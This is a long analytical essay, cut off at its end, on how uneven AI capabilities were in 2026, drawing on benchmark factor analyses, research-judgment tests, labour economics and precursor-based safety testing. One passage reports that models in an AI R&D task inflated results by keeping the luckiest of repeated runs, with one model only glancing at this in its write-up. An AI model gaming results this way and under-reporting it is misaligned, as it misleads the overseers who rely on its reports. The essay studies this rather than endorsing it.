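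The names of the abilities can be misleading. Every model since 2023 has beaten the human groups on the science axis, including models that could do little useful research. The lab attributes this to the tests, which depend more on remembering facts from a whole field than on doing science. People's lead in legacy question answering is even less informative. Nobody had run the tests most typical of that ability on models released after mid-2024, and older models already scored around 90% on most of them.

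#### How secure the four abilities are

The four-ability version predicted scores that the lab had held out much better than the one-ability version did, and the difference was about 30 times its standard error. A three-ability version also did worse than the four-ability one. But the comparison included people as well as models, so it doesn't show how many abilities are needed to describe models alone.

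Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit them equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities, so the lab added two assumptions about which test-takers are better.

One assumption is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and that a committee is at least as good as any one of its members. This links groups of people who mostly took different tests, but it also means that part of the estimated human profile comes from the assumption rather than the data. A chemist, for example, could be worse than other graduates at visual puzzles. The other assumption is that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The data can override this, but where scores are missing, the assumption could hide an ability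 that got worse.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four runs placed the groups of people differently. In six runs, the best models probably surpassed average people in fluid intelligence. In the other four, they were still below average people in fluid intelligence but close to passing every group of people in agentic capabilities. Both versions fit the scores equally well. The four abilities are therefore better established than the comparisons with people, which for agentic tasks rest on only a handful of human measurements.

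The formula also adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Many real tasks don't allow this. Someone who can't read a graph can't answer a question about it, however much science they know. The lab tried a version in which a test-taker needs every relevant ability at once, but the program could not converge on a solution.

### Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

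Researchers can't measure mathematical reasoning directly, so they infer it from test scores. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two ways to check this. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with scores on a geography test (discriminant validity). If the mathematics scores correlate at least as strongly with the geography scores, the tests may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

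Epoch AI's correlations pass the first check more clearly than the second. The correlation is higher between tests in the same category (0.79) than between tests in different ones (0.68), but the difference is small. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is generally capable, but weaker evidence that it is especially strong at mathematics.

Kearns examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, counting and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's number of parameters would predict. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns concluded that this factor reflected model size rather than a real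 general ability.

Kearns then built a model that included size and allowed for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between size and scores. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly corresponded to simple counting and parsing, understanding meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it seems. When Kearns transformed the scores without adjusting for size, the three shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation rather than the size adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Zhu applied a similar transformation to different data, and the leading factor's share rose to 91.8%. Kearns's model predicted unseen tasks slightly better than an older method, but the improvement could easily have been chance. A factor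 that follows size can still be a real ability if larger models are more capable because they are larger.

Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of professional and agentic work measure anything distinct from the academic ones. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was small and depended on the statistical method. Methods based on decision trees did better with the average than with three factors, though they were less accurate overall. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models that these benchmarks measure, but probably not all of them.

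## Where the gaps lie in 2026 and whether they have grown

In late 2026 the leading models are strongest at mathematics, programming and puzzles with fixed rules, and weaker at interpreting photographs and deciding which research is worth doing. Several gaps that were wide earlier in the year have closed. But few tests give the same tasks to people and to several generations of models, so it is much harder to tell whether models have become more uneven overall.

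### Gaps that have closed

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The test now has almost no room to show further improvement, so unsolved problems are a better measure of how good models are at mathematics. By mid-September, OpenAI had published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics (Mollick, *The Overhang*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

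Abstract puzzles used to be a standard example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched, people could solve every game, but the best model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 99.9%.

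ARC Prize, which makes the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it calculated the median number of moves among the people who finished. Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, so the comparison, if anything, slightly understates Astra's advantage.

The 99.9% score depended on OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to have come more from limited memory between moves than from difficulty understanding the puzzles.

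Models have also caught up quickly at Slay the Spire, a commercial strategy game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

### Photographs and clocks

Vision has not improved as evenly. In the AI Index, people were 40 points ahead at reading analogue clocks, but that result predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't measure how well the newest models tell the time. Elorian's test of photographs and video included Astra, and people were still almost 40 points ahead in October.

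Astra had by then reached the top of ARC-AGI-3, which is also visual. One possible reason for the difference is that a game board can be written down exactly. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into a compact shorthand of coordinates, rules and planned moves, and worked from that. A photograph of a crowded shelf is much harder to reduce to symbols without losing important detail. This is only a guess, but it fits the finding that general-purpose systems have most trouble with precise geometry.

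### From simple errors to taste and judgment

In April 2025, Mollick applied the term "Jagged AGI" to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. He called such models superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to find out where AI worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). His November 2026 criticism of Claude Fable 5.2 is narrower. He now counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he thinks the remaining shortfall is mainly in taste and judgment.

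Mollick based this on a handful of demanding requests. In one, he asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the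 business, which is the harder part.

The website for the poet W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course showed the weaknesses most clearly. After Mollick complained that the first version was boring, Fable's next attempt was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also gave confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after being told about it.

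Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell an AI weakness from a difference in taste or a vague request. A human designer given the same short prompt might also have needed several attempts. These are one person's trials of one model, with no human comparison, so they describe the remaining gap better than they measure it. Mollick does not treat the gap as permanent and wonders "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last.

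### Tests of research judgment

Several benchmarks from 2026 test a more specific kind of judgment, knowing what research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

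The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and nearly all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic work.

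An answer counts as correct if it matches the researchers' preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before talking to one another. They could discuss and revise their judgments, whereas the models judged from the text alone. A commenter on the *TASTE* post doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test is good evidence that models don't yet share the researchers' preferences, but weaker evidence that the models choose worse research.

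Two other tests found almost opposite weaknesses. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

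The different standards may explain some of this. A proposal scores well in IdeaTaste if it resembles what people went on to do, so the test measures how well AI predicts researchers' choices rather than how good its ideas are. A better method that nobody used would count against the model.

#### Designing experiments

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote and ran the code for all of them. This separates skill at designing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip.

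The researchers also paid 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to direct the same coding AI, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

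Jaffe and Sherburn's result is a counterexample to the idea that AI lacks research judgment, but it covers only the part of research that is easiest to practise. They deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and an automatic score, and did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

#### Inventing a training method

Models can fail even at tasks that can be scored automatically. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a technique for training language models that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

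On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training down, and it inflated the result by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the luckiest. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. In its reasoning, it described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

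Owen and Bye set a high standard by comparing each model with a successful paper, since many human projects fail and never become papers. A fairer baseline would give several human teams the same budget and starting point as the models. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also failed to match the SDPO paper's result, even though their training data probably included the paper, so novelty was not the only obstacle. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several bad experiments.

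Models did well at designing experiments and badly at inventing a method, although both tasks had a numerical score. Whether a program can check a task therefore does not fully explain where models remain weak. Inventing a method required a new idea and a long series of correct decisions, and each full training run gave the model only a little information about what had gone wrong.

### One new model, very different gains

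The size of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. Both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad average from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Willison (2026). Astra scored two points higher than Sol on the company's index for coding agents.

Newer models did far better than an older one on Zero Energy, a practice computer network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test whether AI can find and exploit its own route into a well-defended organisation. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network has no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). In biology, by contrast,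 SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump.

Part of the contrast could come from the scoring, because steady progress can look like a new ability when a test has long tasks and counts only complete successes. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and every one has to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of attacks (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 82%. A test that gives credit for each step would show an improvement of 19 percentage points, but a test that counts only complete attacks would show an improvement of about 81.

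### Whether progress has sped up everywhere

If reinforcement learning mainly helps with checkable tasks, progress on those tasks should have accelerated while progress on others did not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people if a model can complete it half the time
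- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine-learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked how well each curve predicted later models, mainly over the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. This is a better test than checking which curve fits best in hindsight, since a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

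Progress on the first three measures sped up. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for all the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The faster pace seems to have continued since. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

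Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. If the exception is real, it would support Karpathy's view that for AI to improve quickly at a task, developers have to care about the task as well as be able to check the results, since a program scores WeirdML too.

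Epoch AI doubts that the speed-up extends to work that is hard to check. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and which suit reinforcement learning. This caution is sensible, but the analysis could not test it because it included no measure of open-ended work.

#### The same tests, with and without acceleration

TasteVal comes closer to measuring judgment, but its results depend heavily on the scale used. Leading models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, when measured by how much computing time they save. When measured by the quality of their final results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

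Both can be true because experiments usually have diminishing returns. If doubling the computing time improves a result by only 5%, a model whose results are 10% better than an expert's can match the expert with roughly a quarter of the computing time, a fourfold gain in efficiency. Efficiency matters to someone short of computing power, while the final result matters more to someone asking whether AI makes better discoveries.

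### Whether models have become less alike

Another test for growing unevenness is whether one general factor still accounts for most of the differences between models. Krakauer grouped models into four periods and repeated the principal component analysis in each. The table uses MMLU (a test of general knowledge), GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
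|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In the second period, every company built larger models in much the same way, so the models' abilities rose together. Later, companies began to specialise in different designs, code, long reasoning and tool use. In the last period, a second component seemed to separate models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall many facts.

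The fall fits the idea that reinforcement learning made models more uneven, but the samples are very small. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would give a first component of about 60% by chance, so the 64% in the last row means almost nothing. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is better supported but still uncertain. With only seven models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96.

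Saturation could also lower the correlation between tests without any specialisation. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a random error of 2 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores correlate at 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96. If the models are all near the top and the standard deviation has shrunk to 2 points, the correlation falls to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Krakauer points out that tests lose their usefulness in this way, and three of the four tests in the table were old and fairly easy by 2025.

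#### Whether one skill comes at the expense of another

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between five tests then became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model that is better at one skill is worse at another.

Arithmetic alone explains the average correlation. The general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so subtracting it leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for each model, and a score above zero on one test has to be offset by the others. The correlations among K such scores average about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. Evidence of a trade-off would have to come from particular pairs. Some pairs do stand out, such as MATH and the science test GPQA, whose correlation stayed strongly positive across the whole sample. But within separate periods it fell from 0.92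 to 0.13, so it may reflect which models were in the sample more than a lasting link between the skills.

Even if the general factor had reliably fallen, that would show only that models had become less alike, not that each one had become more jagged.

### Whether stronger models vary more from question to question

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) studied variation within each model. They asked 30 versions of 19 models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too close to an earlier one, and its score was the number of acceptable ideas. The score has no maximum, so the test cannot saturate.

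The number of ideas varied more from question to question in stronger models. A weak model produced a few ideas for every question, while the best models produced long lists for some and very few for others. Much of the gain in their average came from the long lists.

Some increase in spread is normal when counts rise. A model that produces 5 to 20 ideas and another that produces 15 to 60 are equally uneven in relative terms, although the second has three times the range. But the strongest models here still had some very low counts, which would not be expected if all counts had grown proportionally. This is the clearest sign in these studies that improvement can widen the gaps within a model. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and another AI judged the ideas. No people answered the questions, and they too might have a great deal to say about some and little about others.

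In the scores used to illustrate the jaggedness index, by contrast, the newer Gemini model performed more evenly than the older one on two tests. Neither result is broad enough to show whether unevenness has grown overall. It seems to have grown on some lists of tasks and shrunk on others.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to blame

Even if AI performance had clearly become more uneven, that would not show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Epoch AI notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning within the same few months that models started writing out their reasoning and using more computing power when answering.

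In Mathur and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended thinking and 31 to 35 with it. The underlying model was the same, so the improvement came from extended thinking rather than further training. But earlier training had presumably taught the model to use the extra time well, so the two causes are not fully separate.

Newer models also learn from newer data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on Owen and Bye's task by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it seems to have remembered. Someone who saw only the scores might have attributed the gain to better training, when it mostly came from the publication of the SDPO paper.

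In a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, which could improve every part of training at once.

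#### Tests chosen for what AI can't do

New benchmarks tend to target whatever models still fail. ARC Prize describes its series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and replaces each test when models master it. *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of elementary prompts from Kelly and colleagues, kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses but misleading about how common those weaknesses are.

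Suppose that people beat AI at 40 out of 100 everyday tasks in one year and at 10 in the next. A researcher who builds a new test each year from the tasks where people are ahead could report an AI score of 20% both times, even though three quarters of the weaknesses had gone. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make a related point about tests of AI's strengths, which often compare new models with older ones instead of with people and favour tasks that are easy to grade.

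Saturated benchmarks also make it hard to measure how capable models are at the tasks they do well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure how long a task Astra could do without writing out its reasoning, based on the time a person would need. The central estimate was 7.2 hours, but the range ran from 13 minutes to no upper limit. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few questions it could fail to narrow the estimate.

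These two problems bias the measured trend in opposite directions. Saturated tests make unevenness look smaller because they hide further growth in a model's strengths. New tests built around failures focus on its weaknesses, so unevenness looks as large as ever. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Measurements that would isolate the effect

Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires scores for the same model before and after it. A developer could save a copy of each new model just before reinforcement learning and give both versions the same tests. The earlier copy would first need a little fine-tuning to follow instructions.

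The list of tasks should stay the same from year to year and include both checkable and open-ended work. A stated group of people should do all of it, and it needs questions hard enough to leave the best models room to improve. The gap is then how much further above people a model is on the checkable tasks than on the open-ended ones, in human standard deviations. These invented figures show why the copy from before reinforcement learning matters:

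| | Gap before RL | Gap after RL | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2026 model | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The gap in the finished models grew from 1.0 to 1.5 because the earlier stages of training added 0.7 to it, while the contribution from reinforcement learning fell by 0.2. Someone who tested only the finished models might wrongly blame reinforcement learning for the growth.

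A before-and-after comparison still can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra training of any kind. To separate them, the developer would train a second copy of the model by imitation, on the same problems and for the same amount of computing time. The developer could also train a third copy with reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, using a reward model. The small experiments described earlier made parts of this comparison, mostly once and on models much less capable than frontier models. Repeating the full comparison with each model generation would show whether the effect of reinforcement learning grows as training runs get longer.

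Each copy should also answer under several limits on how much it can reason. If the gap appears only when reasoning is long, reinforcement learning and the computing time spent on answering produce it together, and dividing the gap between them would make little sense.

Grading is the weak point of any such series. The gain in the consultant experiment shrank when new people graded the same kind of work, and changing the AI judge could also shrink a measured gain. Graders would have to mark a sample of old answers alongside the new ones, without knowing which were which. The questions need checking too, since Mantell and Stewart report that three of the four benchmarks Epoch AI had most recently graded were flawed.

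Some material for the open-ended half already exists. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of the kind of argument used in philosophy and in forecasting the future of AI, where no experiment can quickly settle who is right. TASTE could be added to the list if it had many more pairs. Outside researchers could start with open models whose developers release versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but only the leading companies can run the full comparison on their own strongest models.

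## What unevenness means for whole jobs and for safety tests

An AI system can excel at most of a job and still be unable to do the whole job, because one weak step can spoil the result. Unevenness also complicates safety testing, because a model that fails an easy test may still be able to do something harder and more dangerous.

### One weak step in ten

Suppose a job has ten steps, all of them have to succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. An AI gets nine of the steps right 99% of the time and the tenth right 30% of the time. Its chance of completing the job is 0.99⁹ × 0.30, or about 27%. Some changes help much more than others:

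| Change | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The nine strong steps become perfect | 30% |
| The weak step rises to 90% | 82% |
| The AI gets five tries at the weak step, and a program recognises success | 76% |
| A person who is right 95% of the time does the weak step | 87% |

Improving a step multiplies the chance of completing the job by the ratio of the step's new success rate to its old one. Going from 99% to 100% multiplies that chance by 1.01, while going from 30% to 90% triples it. The average success rate per step doesn't show how much a weak step lowers the overall chance. The original AI averages 92.1% per step and completes the job 27% of the time, but an AI that scored 92.1% on every step would complete it 44% of the time.

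If the AI has a 30% success rate on two steps, it completes only 8% of jobs. Raising one of those rates to 90% brings job completion to 25%, a gain of 17 percentage points. Then raising the other to 90% as well brings it to 75%, a gain of 50 points.

### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Mollick calls such weak points bottlenecks in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to determine what the evidence supports. The model did in two days what would normally take about 12 years of work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

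They accounted for less than 1% of the errors, so whether this is a bottleneck depends on how many mistakes the reader can accept. The AI made these errors because it lacked access, not intelligence, and access may be easier to fix.

Other bottlenecks don't depend on AI's abilities. Clinical trials need patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires that people review applications. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes six, an AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the whole process by only 40%.

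The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Mollick's example from AI is presentation slides. For over a year, models could summarise a book well, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. The slides improved suddenly when Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a picture. This is the jump from 27% to 82% in the table.

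Mollick sensibly advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, but the last bottleneck is easier to identify after it is gone. When two steps are weak, someone who fixes only the first would see little change and might wrongly conclude that the fix didn't matter.

### What happens to the rest of the job

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is only one possibility. If a legal case that took ten hours now takes one, the same number of lawyers will have work only if demand for cases grows tenfold. If demand doubles, a fifth as many lawyers can handle all the cases.

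Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the harder problems remain, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do may earn more. If software instead takes over the work that requires the most expertise, more people can do the job and wages may fall.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs in which task qualities multiply, as the success rates did above. Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks, and each task's quality equals the share of the day it gets. The work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the value doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Even a machine with a quality of 0.3 would be worth using, because it would raise the value to 0.3. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add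 up its tasks, so they leave out this effect and exaggerate how many workers AI will displace.

AI may also take over steps that people do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can do in a row. Giving a step in the middle to a person breaks the chain, so it can be cheaper to leave that step to the AI even if the person would do it better. They found that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

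Firms can also redesign the work. *On Jaggedness* argues that existing jobs reflect what suited people before AI, and that firms have a strong incentive to create new sequences of tasks that leave out the steps AI does badly. An AI system's weakness can therefore stop mattering before anyone fixes it.

#### Whether repairing weaknesses hurts workers

Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged AI will tend to complement workers, because people remain valuable where it is weak. Smoother AI might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. They offer this as a hypothesis to test.

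Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, show that the effect of AI progress on workers' income depends on how people and AI work together. In their model, problems need two kinds of knowledge, such as mathematics, where AI is stronger, and judgment, where people are stronger. When an AI gets stuck, it can ask a person. Improving the AI's mathematics always raises workers' income, because the AI stops asking questions that people couldn't have answered.

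Improving an AI's judgment can raise or lower people's income. If a person can supply the judgment while the AI does the mathematics, the improvement removes the questions on which people were useful, and their income falls. If the person and the AI can each only hand over a complete solution, people can't help when the mathematics is beyond them. An AI with better judgment then wastes less of their time, and if it is far enough ahead in mathematics, their income rises. The model can't forecast wages, because it assumes that everyone has the same skills and that computing power is plentiful, but it shows that fixing AI's weaknesses need not hurt workers.

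### Whether the weak spots will last

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes a series of pictures that the writer Tomas Pueyo drew to show progress in AI. Human ability is a circle of fixed size, and AI is an irregular blob that starts inside it. The blob grows and pushes spikes out through the circle. By the end it is still jagged, but even its weakest points lie outside the circle.

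This argument works even if AI's abilities stay uneven. If an AI gets nine steps right 99.9% of the time and the tenth 96% of the time, it is weaker at the tenth, but a person who gets each step right 95% of the time would still do worse than the AI on all ten. Recent progress gives Pueyo some support. In December 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge used the ARC-AGI-3 games as an example of a deep gap in AI's abilities, and within a year GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on them.

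Mollick replies that AI may be so jagged that it never quite covers what people do. His main example is memory. Models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and developers may find this harder to fix than they expect. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew Pueyo's blob as a star whose spikes get longer while the gaps between them stay deep. In another version, Fraser also drew human ability as a star, with different spikes, in which case people and AI could keep helping each other.

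Mollick's own account of reverse salients, the bottlenecks that hold back a whole system, weakens his reply. If companies keep finding and fixing the worst bottleneck, they could run out of them. Mollick thinks each advance so far has left new gaps for people to fill, but that pattern may not continue.

Toner gives more specific reasons to expect weak spots to last. Besides the difficulty of checking some kinds of work, she points to four obstacles:

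- **Context.** A programmer can paste a whole codebase into an AI's input. A colleague who manages Toner's research centre's finances has to know which university guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
- **Opponents.** Nobody is trying to trick the AI a scientist uses for research, but customers, hackers and enemy armies may try to trick other systems.
- **Physical work.** Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds that they don't quite work, and tries again. An adviser who has done this for decades knows things that are hard to learn from text.
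- **Relationships.** Chatting with one person is much easier than managing a meeting of people with different goals, or earning a supplier's trust over years.

Better models may not remove all of these quickly, because some depend on the setting as well as the model. But Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, so she and Pueyo disagree mostly about what matters. He focuses on where AI ends up, while she argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will determine who gains power and who loses work.

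The strongest reply to Toner is that AI could soon do AI research and fix its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues also consider this possible, though they expect jaggedness to last. AI research of this kind would work well for skills that developers can train and measure, and less well for learning an employer's unwritten rules.

Researchers could test these views by following a fixed list of whole jobs and recording when AI first beats people on the average step and when it first beats them on the step it does worst. The gap between the two dates should be short if Pueyo is right and long if Toner is, especially in jobs with her four obstacles. They could also check whether weaknesses shrink as models improve generally or only after developers train for each one. Existing records can't settle the question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that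 AI has passed human experts on a growing number of tasks since 2023, but these are bounded tasks that are easy to evaluate, which both sides would expect AI to master first.

### When an easy test can rule out a dangerous ability

Developers want to know that a dangerous ability is coming before a model has it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how companies' safety plans try to do this. The developer identifies a possible harm, chooses a precursor ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and tests each model for it. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. If a model has the precursor ability, the developer stops development until it has taken precautions.

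A model's failure on a precursor test rules out the dangerous ability only if models always gain the easier skill first. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption rigorously. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a skill that usually develops earlier from one that another skill relies on. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl, so a baby who can't crawl may still be able to walk.

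Suppose researchers gave 100 models both a precursor test and a test of the dangerous ability, with these invented results:

| | Fails dangerous task | Passes dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes precursor | 30 (early warning) | 20 (dangerous and detected) |
| Fails precursor | 46 (correctly cleared) | 4 (order violation) |

The four models in the last cell are order violations. They can do the dangerous task but not the supposedly easier one, so the precursor test would wrongly clear them.

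The dangerous models that failed the precursor make up only 4% of all the models, but they are 8% of the 50 that failed it and 17% of the 24 dangerous ones. The 8% is the chance that a model is dangerous after a tester sees it fail the precursor, and the 17% is how often the test misses a dangerous model.

A precursor test can only miss a model that has the dangerous ability, so until such a model exists, the test will have no recorded misses, however unreliable it is. Even if ten dangerous models had all passed the precursor test, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Models from one company also share much of their training, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent cases.

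### Right on hard questions, wrong on easy ones

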